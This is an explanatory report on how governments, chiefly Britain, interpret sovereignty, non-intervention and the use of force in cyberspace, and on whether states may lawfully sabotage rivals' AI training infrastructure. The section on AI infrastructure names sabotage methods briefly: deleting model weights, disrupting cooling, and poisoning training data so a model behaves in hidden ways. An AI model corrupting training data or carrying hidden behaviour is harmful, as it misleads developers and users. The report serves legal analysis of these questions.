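# National positions on international law in cyberspace and the legality of sabotaging AI training infrastructure

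## What is a national position on cyber law, and why does it matter for AI?

A national position is a government's published statement of how it thinks international law applies to what states do in cyberspace. Most come from foreign ministries, though Britain has delivered several as speeches by its Attorneys General. No treaty sets out in detail what one state may do to computers in another, so governments have worked out their answers from older, more general law, above all the United Nations Charter of 1945. They disagree most sharply about sovereignty. Britain said in 2018 that international law contains no separate rule against violating another state's sovereignty by cyber means, while most governments that have addressed the question say it does.

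National positions matter for AI because the computers that train AI models are on some state's territory, and strategists now openly discuss whether a rival might sabotage them. No special rule covers such sabotage, so its legality would depend on the general rules of international law. National positions are the main public evidence of how governments interpret those rules.

### How governments came to publish their views

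The security of information technology has been on the UN General Assembly's agenda since the late 1990s. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, trace the work that followed, which began in Groups of Governmental Experts, small panels to which only some states sent a member. The group that reported in 2013 was the first to agree expressly that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to states' use of information and communications technology. Its members also accepted that the "international norms and principles that flow from sovereignty" apply. Governments can accept that phrase whether they think sovereignty is binding in itself or a background idea from which other rules derive, which probably helped the experts agree on it.

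In 2015 the next group listed the principles it considered central, including non-intervention and the ban on the threat or use of force. Its successor ended in 2017 without a consensus report, partly because its members could not agree on how international law applies. From 2019 to 2021, a sixth expert group worked alongside an Open-Ended Working Group, which was open to every UN member. The Working Group reported first, with the consent of the whole membership. The expert group soon followed with a more detailed report and a compendium of its members' national views. Both bodies encouraged other governments to share theirs.

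A second working group met from 2021 to 2025, and its debate shifted to whether existing law is enough. Australia, Japan, Switzerland, the European Union and others thought it was and wanted to focus on applying it. Russia, China, Iran, Cuba, Pakistan and others proposed new binding rules. Brazil and the Philippines saw no contradiction between the two approaches, since discussing existing law might eventually lead to new law.

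The Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum, took over in 2026. Switzerland, speaking for 33 states at the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), proposed five areas of law for structured discussion, starting with sovereignty and the prohibition of intervention. Thirteen years after the experts agreed that the law applies, a large group of governments still treats its most basic content as an open question. The forum's agenda also leaves room for new binding obligations. Tonga, on behalf of the Pacific Islands Forum, warned against moving to such obligations before smaller states have the lawyers to judge whether the existing rules have gaps.

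Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, an October article for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), counts 37 states that have published a position paper of their own. The European Union told the United Nations session that over 100 states had taken a position, a figure that also includes every member of an organisation with a common text. The two organisations with such a text are the African Union, which has 55 members, and the European Union, which has 27. Together they account for 82 states, so nineteen more from outside both unions would take the total past 100.

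The smaller figure has grown slowly. UNIDIR's *A Compendium of Good Practices* put it at 29 in 2024, with more than half of those states belonging to the UN's group of Western European and other states. It is now 37, still under a fifth of the UN's membership. Readers who want to know what a government thinks about a particular kind of intrusion will usually need that government's own paper, because a text that dozens of governments must approve tends to stay general. But the larger figure also matters for determining what the law is.

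### What a position is worth in law

Much of the law that these papers describe is customary international law, which is unwritten and forms when states generally follow a practice and accept it as legally required or permitted. Lawyers call that acceptance *opinio juris*. The standard guide to identifying custom is the *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), by the International Law Commission, a UN body that codifies and develops international law. The guide is not legally binding. The Commission's official history, *Identification of customary international law*, records that the General Assembly "took note" of the conclusions in December 2018 and encouraged their circulation.

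Custom requires both state practice and a matching belief about the law. Governments roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but they don't believe the law requires it, so the habit creates no rule. The Commission calls a belief about the law that no practice supports "mere aspiration". The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be universal or flawless. The International Court of Justice held in its *Nicaragua* judgment that a state strengthens a rule when it breaks it and then pleads an exception, because the state is accepting that the rule exists.

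Cyber operations fit this scheme badly. Under the United Nations conclusions, conduct contributes to custom only if other states know about it, and states carry out most intrusions in secret. Prohibitions raise a further difficulty because the practice that supports them consists largely of not acting. A government may stay out of its neighbour's servers because it thinks the law forbids entry, because it lacks the skill, or because it has no interest in what is there, and outside observers cannot tell which. A published statement can make the reason clear. The Commission treated an express public statement that custom permits or forbids a practice as the clearest indication of *opinio juris*, and added that a statement denying the rule may cancel the effect of conduct that happens to comply with it. States may make such statements alone or jointly, so the African Union and European Union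 texts carry some weight here.

What states say therefore counts for more in this field than in most. But the Commission gave more weight to practice that burdens a state or goes against its clear interests, and a position paper by itself places little burden on a state.

A national position may also help interpret a treaty. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the use of force without defining force, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties' later agreement and practice help settle what a treaty means. A government that explains which cyber operations it would regard as force contributes to that interpretation. Other passages in the same paper may be only policy. "States should show restraint," for example, expresses a preference rather than a legal view such as "international law prohibits this."

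In September 2025, Agnes Kasper, who heads the law branch of NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, told a Council of Europe committee of legal advisers how government lawyers view the legal weight of national positions. She and two colleagues had written a handbook for states on drafting positions, after roundtables with officials from 46 states. An overwhelming majority of participants thought that positions have some legal weight, at least where the wording is precise enough, but they differed considerably on why. Very few thought a position could bind the state that issued it, as a formal promise would. Many accepted that positions could count in interpreting treaties, and their role as evidence of *opinio juris* seemed clear at least in theory. Participants were split on whether a position might also count as state practice, since one document would then supply both elements of a customary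 rule.

The Commission's answer only partly resolves that worry. It accepted that statements can count as practice, and that the same material can be evidence of both practice and legal belief if each is examined separately. But it also thought that statements are often more useful as evidence of legal belief. A rule supported only by position papers would formally satisfy the Commission's method, but the evidence for it would still seem rather weak.

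A 2026 study by Kubo Mačák of the University of Exeter, one of Kasper's co-authors, addressed the same problem. According to Scottish Legal News' *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions*, Mačák concluded that positions can help to interpret treaties and identify custom, but that their precise legal weight remains uncertain. He acknowledges this uncertainty despite having good reason to think the positions important, since he leads the team behind the Cyber Law Toolkit, the public database that collects them. He regards them as more than policy because they contain legal reasoning, and suggests that governments state in each paper what legal significance they intend it to have. The International Law Commission or an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice might also help clarify the positions' legal weight.

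A government could carry out the first remedy by writing one paragraph. Some will not want to, because committing to a reading of the law limits what a state can do later. Kasper's slides for the Council of Europe listed "maintaining policy and operational flexibility" among the reasons governments hold back.

Officials at the roundtables worried that other states would take their silence as acquiescence, or tacit acceptance, and the law gives them some grounds for concern. Under the United Nations conclusions, a state's failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that it accepts the practice as lawful, but only if the circumstances called for a reaction and the state knew of the practice and had the time and ability to respond. Silence about an intrusion that a government never discovered is therefore not acceptance. A government is in a weaker position if it publicly identified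 the intruder and then made no legal complaint for years, although it may have explained its restraint on other grounds. It is much less clear whether a state must also respond to other governments' position papers, and the experts at the roundtables cautioned against assuming too much from silence.

### The ladder of rules

The rules that positions discuss form a ladder, on which each step up requires something more serious than the one before.

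1. Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority over its own territory, including the computers there, and governments dispute whether violating it is unlawful in itself.
2. Non-intervention forbids one state to coerce another in matters that the other has a right to decide freely, such as its choice of government or economic policy.
3. The prohibition on the use of force, in Article 2(4) of the Charter, reaches cyber operations whose scale and effects resemble those of physical force.
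4. An armed attack is the gravest use of force, and it gives the victim a right of self-defence under Article 51.

The lowest step, sovereignty, is the most disputed because so much cyber activity happens there. Suppose that one state's hackers disable a foreign company's servers for an afternoon, making no demand and causing no lasting damage. Nobody has been coerced, and few lawyers would call it force. The operation may still be unlawful if sovereignty is a rule, but if it is only a principle, none of the four steps forbids the operation, and the victim has to look for some other obligation that the hackers' state has broken. Governments that accept the rule disagree about how much harm breaks it. The Tallinn Manual, an expert restatement that binds no state, offers one set of tests.

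As South Africa said at the United Nations session, a cyber operation is an internationally wrongful act when it is attributable to a state and breaches one of that state's obligations. The responsible state must then stop the operation and make reparation. If it refuses, the injured state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation or disrupting the responsible state's systems. Countermeasures must stay short of force and aim to make the responsible state stop or repair the wrong.

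Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful response, such as expelling diplomats or withdrawing voluntary aid. A state may use it at any time, even without a prior breach, because it violates no obligation. This matters to a government deciding whether to recognize sovereignty as a binding rule in cyberspace. Denying the rule leaves its own operators more freedom, but if another state's operators carry out similar operations against it, it can't claim a breach of sovereignty. Unless they have broken some other rule, it can respond only with retorsion.

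### AI training infrastructure as a target

AI training infrastructure consists of the data centres, chips, power, cooling, software, data and stored model weights that developers use to train AI models. During training, large numbers of chips work together, often for weeks or months, to adjust the numbers inside a model until it performs well. Those numbers are the model weights, and they are what the developer's spending produces. A saboteur could target any part of this infrastructure. Interfering with the cooling might ruin the chips, while deleting the weights would destroy months of work without physical damage. Data poisoning, which means corrupting the training data so that the resulting model is worse or behaves in hidden ways, could leave every machine running normally and the owner unaware. A legal test based on physical damage would treat the overheated chips and the poisoned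 model very differently.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) did much to popularise the idea that states might sabotage rivals' AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect that a state with sole possession of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate the others, and that its rivals would act to prevent this. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction: any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect the others to sabotage its project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the trigger as a project that rivals perceive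 as an imminent threat to their survival. The methods escalate from spying to covert tampering with a training run, then to open cyberattacks on power or cooling, and finally to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are not advocating attacks. Spying and covert tampering fall low on the legal ladder, where governments disagree most about what the law forbids.

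## What did Britain say about sovereignty in 2018, and has it changed its view?

Britain still holds the view it took in 2018, that sovereignty is not a binding rule of its own in cyberspace. Jeremy Wright, then Attorney General, announced it on 23 May 2018 at Chatham House, a foreign affairs institute in London. No minister had previously put on record a British view of cyber operations and international law. The speech, *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century* (2018), covered self-defence, elections, countermeasures and attribution at some length, but spent four sentences on whether a sovereignty rule exists.

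### The four sentences

Before discussing sovereignty, Wright said that interference in another state becomes unlawful when it breaches the principle of non-intervention. He then turned to operations too mild to count as intervention, which the other state might still regard as an intrusion on its territory. He called this a "contested area".

In his first sentence, Wright said that some people argue for a "cyber specific rule" against interfering with computer networks in another state without its consent, a claim he then rejected. Many supporters of the rule would object to that description. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit, hosted by NATO's cyber defence centre, the CCDCOE, they hold that international law in general prohibits violating another state's sovereignty, and that the prohibition covers computers because international law does. Wright's wording put the burden of proof on his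 opponents, since anyone who proposes a new rule for computers has to show where it comes from. If the rule is an old one that applies generally, the burden falls instead on those who want to exempt computers from it.

In the second sentence he accepted that sovereignty is fundamental to the international system. This cost him little, since both sides agree on it.

Wright's argument is in the third sentence, where he says he is "not persuaded that we can currently extrapolate" from the general principle to a specific rule, or to any prohibition on cyber activity beyond non-intervention. On this view, a principle can be important without its exact prohibitions being clear. Freedom of contract, for example, underlies much of commercial law, but people sue under the particular rules that rest on it rather than for a breach of freedom of contract itself.

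Then came the conclusion: "there is no such rule as a matter of current international law."

Wright first said he was not persuaded that a rule exists, then said that there isn't one. The second claim follows only if states may do whatever the law does not clearly forbid. He did not state that premise, but the government did three years later. He also limited his claim to the law as it stood in 2018, using "currently" in one sentence and "current" in the next, which left room for states to create a rule afterwards.

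### What Wright left in place

"Cyber space is not – and must never be – a lawless world," Wright said, and most of the speech explained which laws apply. If a hostile state interfered with a British nuclear reactor and caused widespread loss of life, Britain could treat the operation as an unlawful use of force or an armed attack, just as it could if the state had used a bomb. Less severe operations could still breach the rule against intervention. Wright thought manipulating an electoral system to alter a result "must surely be a breach", and he said the same of intervening in the fundamental operation of Parliament or in the stability of the financial system.

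Wright said in the speech that an operation against another state's territory, without that state's consent, may break international law "in certain circumstances" even when it falls short of force. He presumably meant circumstances in which the operation is coercive, because he went straight on to discuss non-intervention and later ruled out any prohibition drawn from sovereignty beyond that. Read on its own, the sentence could be mistaken for a rule of territorial sovereignty.

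Wright didn't promise that Britain would tolerate lawful intrusions either. It could still name the culprit and respond with retorsion. Britain had blamed North Korean actors for WannaCry, ransomware that hit 48 National Health Service trusts, and the Russian military for NotPetya, a destructive attack on Ukraine. Wright cited both as examples of naming culprits, but did not say which rule of international law, if any, either attack had broken.

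### The wording of 2021 and 2022

Britain returned to the subject on 3 June 2021, when it published *Application of international law to states' conduct in cyberspace* (2021), its contribution to the sixth UN expert group. The UK government wrote that any prohibition, cyber or otherwise, "must be clearly established either in customary international law or in a treaty". It added that the general concept of sovereignty does not by itself provide a "sufficient or clear basis" for prohibiting cyber conduct beyond what the non-intervention rule already prohibits. The document does not say outright that "there is no such rule".

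Suella Braverman, a later Attorney General, repeated this almost word for word in her speech *International Law in Future Frontiers*, given at Chatham House on 19 May 2022. She presented it as Britain's existing position and spent most of the speech on non-intervention, including a broad reading of coercion.

The newer formula seems milder. Wright denied that a rule exists, whereas the later texts call one kind of evidence for it inadequate. Douglas Wilson, a senior official in the Attorney General's Office, encouraged this reading in the panel discussion after Braverman's speech. According to Chatham House's transcript, he said that a prohibition could still emerge through a treaty or custom, and that Britain had framed its position to show that it was open to that development.

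But the legal result is the same. If a prohibition must be clearly established, and sovereignty provides no clear basis for one, then no prohibition currently exists, which is what Wright said. The 2021 statement adds the premise missing from his argument but doesn't state the conclusion. Its openness to change isn't new either, because Wright had limited his claim to current law.

On the same panel, Kevin Heller, an academic who defends the strictest form of the sovereignty rule, asked whether an intelligence agency would violate international law by copying terabytes of classified documents from a foreign government's computers without harming the machines. Shehzad Charania, the legal director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, said that in the British view it would not. He added that nearly every state accepts espionage as lawful, so his answer alone doesn't distinguish Britain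 from governments that recognise a sovereignty rule but exempt spying from it. Wilson went further, saying that the government's lawyers had found no specific prohibition on espionage or on "certain other kinds of cyber effect" below the level of intervention. Officials usually use "effect" to mean disrupting or altering something, so his statement covers some sabotage as well as spying.

Wilson also explained how the British view fits with the protection that states plainly have on their own territory. In that view, sovereignty gives rise to specific rules, which bar states from using force against each other or intervening in each other's affairs, and which govern overflight, passage by sea and the enforcement of one state's laws inside another. A foreign aircraft that enters a country's airspace without permission breaks the rule on overflight, so the entry is unlawful even without a general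 rule of sovereignty. Britain can find no equivalent rule for entry into a computer. Wilson accepted that this leaves gaps, and offered the personal view that gaps are a feature of international law and "not necessarily always a bug".

The one real difference between 2018 and 2021 is the phrase "by itself", which applies to arguments that deduce a rule from the idea of sovereignty, not to arguments from custom. Britain's test allows custom to establish a prohibition, so every government that publishes a paper calling sovereignty a binding rule adds to the case Britain has to answer. Wilson replied that states that accept a rule, such as France and Canada, come to "very different answers" about its substance. That is a fair reason to doubt that a clear rule exists, although states often agree that something is forbidden well before they agree on exactly what the prohibition covers.

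In 2021, the government took the same approach to "due diligence". Some states hold that international law requires them to take reasonable steps to stop others from using their territory for harmful cyber operations. Britain replied that there was not yet enough state practice to establish such a rule. It asks for clear proof of any new obligation in cyberspace, and sovereignty is the best-known example.

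### The attempt to move on

Braverman wanted to leave the dispute behind. She said that sovereignty and non-intervention are "two sides of the same coin", and quoted a British statement of 1966 that non-intervention flows from the sovereign equality of states. Supporters of a sovereignty rule would accept all of that, because the 1966 statement makes sovereignty a source of the rule on intervention but leaves open whether it is also the source of other rules.

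She argued, more practically, that states should concentrate on which acts are unlawful and worry less about why. She listed examples in four sectors: energy, essential medical care, economic stability and democratic processes. Wilson described lawyers from different countries reaching the same conclusion through different reasoning, and credited the idea to fellow panellist Harriet Moynihan. Moynihan had found in a Chatham House research paper, *The Application of International Law to State Cyberattacks*, that breaches of non-intervention and breaches of sovereignty often overlap. How much they overlap, she wrote, depends on how one defines coercion and on whether trivial violations of sovereignty count.

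Elizabeth Wilmshurst, who chaired the discussion, was not convinced. The argument reminded her of police officers who tell a suspect that they will prosecute but don't know what for, and that this doesn't matter because everyone agrees the suspect did wrong.

Her objection is strongest outside the four sectors. If a foreign state shuts down a hospital's computers, most governments will call the act unlawful, whichever rule they prefer. A private company's data centre is a harder case. Braverman's list was not exhaustive, and cutting the power to a whole district would fall within her energy examples. But corrupting one company's AI model files resembles nothing on the list, so the choice of rule could decide whether that act was unlawful.

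### British statements since 2022

Britain has continued to make statements on cyber law at the United Nations, but none of them changes its 2018 view on sovereignty. In March 2024 it addressed the second open-ended working group (OEWG). The UK government's *UK Statements at the Seventh substantive session of the OEWG* cover the law of armed conflict and state responsibility, and propose discussing scenarios in sectors such as health care, energy and elections, but they don't discuss sovereignty. In October 2025 the UK government told a General Assembly committee that responsible behaviour rests on existing law, listing the UN Charter, state responsibility, human rights law and humanitarian law.

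Britain made its most recent statement in July 2026, at the first substantive session of the Global Mechanism. According to the UN transcript, the British delegate said that states have the right to use cyber capabilities, subject to restrictions under international law. The 2021 statement used nearly the same terms. On this wording, states are free to act unless international law restricts them. The delegate then listed the subjects on which Britain has published detailed views, namely intervention, countermeasures, the use of force and cyber operations in armed conflict. The list omitted sovereignty, although Britain's view of it is the best known of all. Britain also had not joined the 33 states whose list of topics for discussion began with sovereignty.

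The omission probably reflects tactics more than doubt. Most of those who have spoken on the subject disagree with Britain, so it gains little by reopening the argument with them. Staying quiet for too long may be risky, though, because under the International Law Commission's conclusions on custom, a state that objects to a rule while it is forming can remain outside it only if it maintains the objection. Britain's published statements probably suffice for now, but if a sovereignty rule became firmly established, other governments might ask whether Britain had kept objecting.

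### The National Cyber Force

Towards the end of the 2018 speech, Wright said that Britain's National Offensive Cyber Programme was "building a dedicated capability" to act in cyberspace. He argued that every state has the right to develop such a capability, and that doing so does not destabilise cyberspace because each state must use it in accordance with international law. He defended offensive operations on the ground that the law constrains them, but in the same speech he rejected one of the constraints that other lawyers had proposed.

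In 2020 Britain set up the National Cyber Force, which puts intelligence and defence staff under one command and draws mainly on the experience of GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence. The government defines offensive cyber operations as "adding, deleting or manipulating data on systems or networks" to produce a physical, virtual or cognitive effect. A rule of sovereignty might restrict such operations against systems in another country, depending on the version of the rule and the harm caused.

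The force described its methods in a 2023 paper, *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*. MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues (2026) summarise its main ideas in *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects*, a collection they edited and the force funded. Operations can target what adversaries think as well as what their machines do, work best when linked into campaigns, and should always be precise, accountable and calibrated. Few countries have published anything comparable. But the editors also report an "almost complete lack of primary evidence" about the operations the force has carried out, so outsiders can't check whether it follows these principles.

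The principles are also not a legal concession. In its March 2024 statements, the UK government offered the paper as an example of openness about behaviour that is "not only lawful but also responsible", which implies that responsibility goes beyond what the law requires. Britain chose precision and calibration as limits and could loosen them without breaking any law, whereas a binding rule of sovereignty would be harder to revise. One contributor to the 2026 collection, an official of the force who signs as "DW", already argues that some of the principles may need to change by the 2030s.

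The lawyers who explain the legal position have close ties to the people who conduct operations. Wilson had been GCHQ's legal director before moving to the Attorney General's Office, and Charania had moved in the opposite direction. Wilson told the Chatham House audience that the Attorney General and his superior at GCHQ had asked him to "make the case for the legal framework that underpins some of the capabilities". The lawyers therefore knew what the operators needed. This is normal in government, and it does not settle whether those needs shaped the law the lawyers described.

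### How lawyers received the speech

The first reactions from American lawyers were favourable. Matthew Waxman of Columbia Law School, a former State Department official, responded within hours in *U.K. Outlines Position on Cyberattacks and International Law* (2018). He called the sovereignty position important, with implications for intelligence work and offensive cyber operations, and welcomed the speech as a step towards settling the law among allies. He also listed points that Wright had not fully explained, including how the law would treat operations that cause enormous harm without injuring anyone or directly destroying anything, such as one that shuts down the banking system for a long time.

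A longer article on the legal website Just Security praised Wright's "resounding rejection" of a sovereignty rule and said no state had previously given an official view on the question. One of its authors had already argued in print for the same conclusion. The article carried a disclaimer that it did not represent the views of US Cyber Command.

Its main argument was operational. Attackers usually work through computers in many countries, often ones they have taken over without the owners' knowledge. Under a strong rule of sovereignty, a state that wanted to stop an attack by disabling a server in an uninvolved third country would first need that country's consent, and the attack might be over before the reply came. On Wright's view, the state may act without asking, provided that the action does not amount to intervention.

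This is a serious difficulty for pure sovereignty, which forbids any unauthorised access. It is less of a problem for the effects-based view, since briefly blocking a hijacked server might do too little harm to count as a violation. Inconvenience to the defender is a reason to want the law to be permissive, but it is not evidence that the law is permissive. The paper conceded that Wright had given "the considered view of but one state", and expressed the hope that others would follow.

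Other governments have published their views, but none appears to have adopted Britain's outright. The United States has come closest. The CCDCOE lists Canada, Germany and the Netherlands among the states that expressly accept the Tallinn Manual's account of how a cyber operation violates sovereignty. France goes further and treats any unauthorised penetration of its systems as a violation. At the 2022 discussion, Wilmshurst said that Britain was in "a fairly small minority" and quoted Michael Schmitt, the American scholar who directed the work on the Tallinn Manual, as calling Britain "intransigent" on this point.

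Charania thought that dividing states into Britain and everyone else was too simple. Brazil, he said, treats even the interception of communications as a breach of sovereignty, and Canada and the Netherlands are much closer to Britain than to Brazil, even though they accept the sovereignty rule. He was probably right about spying and minor intrusions. But Canada and the Netherlands differ more from Britain on operations that do lasting damage without coercing anyone, because their lawyers, unlike British ones, could call such operations violations of sovereignty.

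## Is respect for sovereignty a binding rule or only a principle?

Gary Corn and Robert Taylor made a detailed case for the British view in *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* (2017), a year before Wright announced it. Corn was the most senior legal adviser at US Cyber Command, which carries out American military cyber operations, and Taylor had been a high-ranking Pentagon lawyer. The paper gave their personal views, but Corn's job at the time was to advise the people whose operations a sovereignty rule would restrict. Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul, the director and the managing editor of the second Tallinn Manual, defended the rule in *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2017), a brief reply in the same journal, and gave their evidence in a longer article, *Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2017). They also had a stake, because Corn and Taylor were attacking the manual's Rule 4, which forbids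 cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty.

Both pairs agree that the prohibitions on force and intervention rest on sovereignty. They disagree about whether a state that breaks neither prohibition can still act unlawfully by violating sovereignty alone. Corn and Taylor's argument that it cannot has four premises:

1. States may do whatever international law does not forbid.
2. A prohibition therefore needs proof in state practice and opinio juris, and for cyber operations below the level of intervention there is too little of either.
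3. States have long spied on each other's territory without treating it as a breach of international law, so secret entry is not unlawful in itself.
4. States have agreed on very different rules for entry by sea, by air and in space, so no universal rule of sovereignty exists that would automatically cover computers.

If all four hold, a state may disable a server abroad without the consent of the government there, provided that the operation does not amount to prohibited intervention or a use of force.

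### The Lotus presumption

The first premise comes from the *Lotus* case, decided in 1927 by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting the trial. The court held that France had to point to a rule forbidding it, because restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. Britain's demand in 2021 that any prohibition be "clearly established" follows the same reasoning.

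Schmitt and Vihul reply with another passage from the same judgment. The Court wrote that the "first and foremost restriction" on a state is that it may not "exercise its power in any form" on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Spector's *In Defense of Sovereignty in the Wake of Tallinn 2.0* (2017) also relies on this passage. Turkey had held its trial in Turkey. For acts on another state's territory, the Court seems to have reversed the presumption, so the acting state must identify a rule that permits them.

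Defenders of the British view can answer that the Court was discussing jurisdiction (the power to make and enforce law) and that sabotage is not law enforcement. Goldsmith and Loomis (2021), in *"Defend Forward" and Sovereignty*, make a similar objection to the Tallinn Manual. They argue that the ban on enforcing one's laws abroad covers acts such as arrests, summonses and orders to produce documents, but not cyber operations with other purposes. That is a fair reading of the context, although "in any form" is a broad phrase. It would also be odd if a state could not send a police officer to seize a foreign server but could send a soldier to wreck it. *Lotus* therefore supports Corn and Taylor's argument less than they suggest, because they need a presumption of freedom for what a state does to computers in other countries, and the case supports one most clearly for what a state does at home.

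### Spies, ships and satellites

States have always sent agents into each other's territory, and those caught usually face a trial or expulsion. Corn and Taylor infer that espionage breaks international law only when the spy's methods break a specific rule, such as the ban on intervention. They say this framework "applies equally" to operations against terrorists' computers in other countries.

Schmitt and Vihul think the history of spying can be read in two ways: it may have produced a customary exception to the rule of territorial sovereignty, or spying on foreign soil may be unlawful and states do it anyway. An exception would need opinio juris, a belief among states that the law permits spying, and governments that spy have seldom claimed a right to do so. Schmitt and Vihul quote the American scholar Quincy Wright, who wrote in 1962 that "a sense of wrong" accompanied the practice. Shehzad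 Charania of GCHQ seems to have disagreed, telling an audience in 2022 that nearly every state accepts espionage as lawful.

Chatham House's research paper objected that pure sovereignty "does not sit easily" with how states deal with each other from day to day, especially in intelligence. That is surely right as a description of what states do. Heller's *In Defense of Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2021) later rejected the espionage objection altogether.

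The argument about spying matters less for sabotage, because the practice Corn and Taylor describe consists of watching, listening and copying. Even if centuries of practice have made those acts lawful, it doesn't follow that a state may also delete files or disable machines, and "applies equally" is only an unsupported assertion that it may.

Corn and Taylor compare the rules for air, sea and space. An aircraft that enters foreign airspace without permission commits a serious breach, but a ship may often pass through a foreign state's territorial sea, and a satellite may orbit over any country. They conclude that sovereignty has no fixed content and that states adapt it to each domain.

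Schmitt and Vihul interpret the same differences as exceptions to a rule. Ships need a special right of "innocent passage" only because entering another state's waters would otherwise be unlawful. Schmitt and Vihul also give the example of a Russian military plane that briefly crosses a corner of Estonian airspace. States treat this as a violation of Estonia's sovereignty, even though nobody considers it a use of force or coercion. Corn and Taylor can reply that air law contains its own specific rule, but they still have to explain where that rule came from.

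Space is the weakest of Schmitt and Vihul's examples. They argue that states had to agree by treaty that nobody owns outer space, which implies that sovereignty would otherwise have extended upwards. But the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, ten years before that treaty, and the countries beneath its orbit did not protest. In at least one domain opened by new technology, then, states did not assume that territorial sovereignty applied.

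The two pairs differ on the default. If foreign territory is inviolable unless states agree otherwise, that rule covers cyber operations until an exception develops. Without that default, states are free to act until they agree on a prohibition. The best evidence on this point comes from the International Court of Justice.

### The rulings on sovereignty

In *Corfu Channel* (1949), its first case, the Court judged two British naval operations in Albanian waters. British warships had struck mines there in 1946, with loss of life, and the Royal Navy later returned without Albania's consent to sweep the channel. The Court held that the first passage was lawful because ships have a right of innocent passage through international straits. No exception covered the minesweeping, which the Court declared a violation of Albanian sovereignty, even though it treated Albania's own failures as extenuating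 circumstances. Britain now denies that a rule against violating sovereignty exists in cyberspace, but according to Schmitt and Vihul, it never argued in *Corfu Channel* that there was no such rule.

In *Nicaragua* (1986), the Court found that the United States had used force against Nicaragua and intervened in its affairs. It separately found that unauthorised flights over the country "directly infringed" the principle of respect for territorial sovereignty. The judges called respect for sovereignty a principle, as Corn and Taylor do, but evidently thought that a state could infringe it.

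*Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2015) is the clearest of the three cases. Nicaragua had dug channels and stationed troops on land that the Court found to be Costa Rican. The Court held unanimously that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's territorial sovereignty, so it saw no need to decide whether Nicaragua had also used force. It treated this finding as adequate satisfaction for Costa Rica's non-material injury. Satisfaction is a remedy for breaking a legal obligation, so the Court must have thought that Nicaragua had broken one.

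Corn and Taylor say in a footnote that the Court's cases involved a substantial military presence, control of territory or violence, and so concern far more serious conduct than a quiet cyber operation. This fits *Armed Activities* (2005), in which Ugandan forces had occupied part of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It doesn't explain why the Court based its decisions on the violation of sovereignty in the other two cases they cite, *Corfu Channel* and *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2015). Schmitt and Vihul somewhat overstate how neatly *Corfu Channel* separates the rules, because the Court also rejected Britain's claim of a right to intervene to secure the mines as evidence. *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* doesn't have this complication.

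The 1960 abduction of Adolf Eichmann is a better answer to the footnote than any of the judgments. Israeli agents seized Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, in Argentina, without bringing an army or controlling any territory. Argentina complained that Israel had violated its sovereignty, and the Security Council, calling such a violation incompatible with the UN Charter, asked Israel to make reparation. Goldsmith and Loomis could classify the abduction as a breach of the ban on enforcing one's laws abroad, but Argentina and the Council described it as a violation of sovereignty.

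### From warships to remote access

In all of these cases a person, a ship or an aircraft crossed a border. In a remote cyber operation the operators stay at home and only signals cross, and states do not treat every unwelcome signal as a violation of sovereignty. Schmitt and Vihul accept that a government does not violate another country's sovereignty by broadcasting propaganda into it from the high seas against its wishes.

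The closest precedents are two disputes over harmful material that entered a state's territory without anyone carrying it in. In 1973 Australia asked the International Court of Justice to stop French nuclear tests in the South Pacific, arguing that fallout violated its sovereignty through "the mere fact of trespass" as well as through the harm it did. Canada made a similar argument after a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over its territory in 1978. The Court dismissed Australia's case on procedural grounds, and Canada settled with Moscow in 1981, so neither claim led to a ruling. The claims show that both governments believed an act committed elsewhere could violate their sovereignty, but they concerned physical substances rather than code.

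The Tallinn experts judged remote operations by their results. Most violations of sovereignty outside cyberspace have involved physical acts, so they reasoned that a remote operation with physical consequences should count too. They also included operations that leave equipment in need of physical repair, such as new hard drives, because a permanently disabled server park is as useless to its owner as one that has burned down. Schmitt and Vihul conclude that the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which destroyed about three-quarters of the computers and servers at the studio's main operations, violated American sovereignty under this test if a state was responsible. Their conclusion is persuasive. Few lawyers would doubt the violation if foreign agents had entered the studio and smashed the same machines, and it is hard to see why causing the damage remotely should be treated differently.

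The analogy implies more than most of its supporters accept. The Court held in *Nicaragua* that high-altitude flights across a border infringe sovereignty, even though such flights damage nothing. If the rulings apply to computers in full, they seem to forbid every unauthorised entry, including most cyber espionage. If a violation requires damage, that requirement must come from somewhere other than the ruling on overflights. Heller concludes that pure sovereignty has a much stronger foundation in general international law than the effects-based view. Goldsmith and Loomis draw the opposite lesson from the same gap. They point out that the manual's commentary cites no legal authority for its thresholds of damage and lost functionality, and they regard those thresholds as the experts' proposals for what the law should be.

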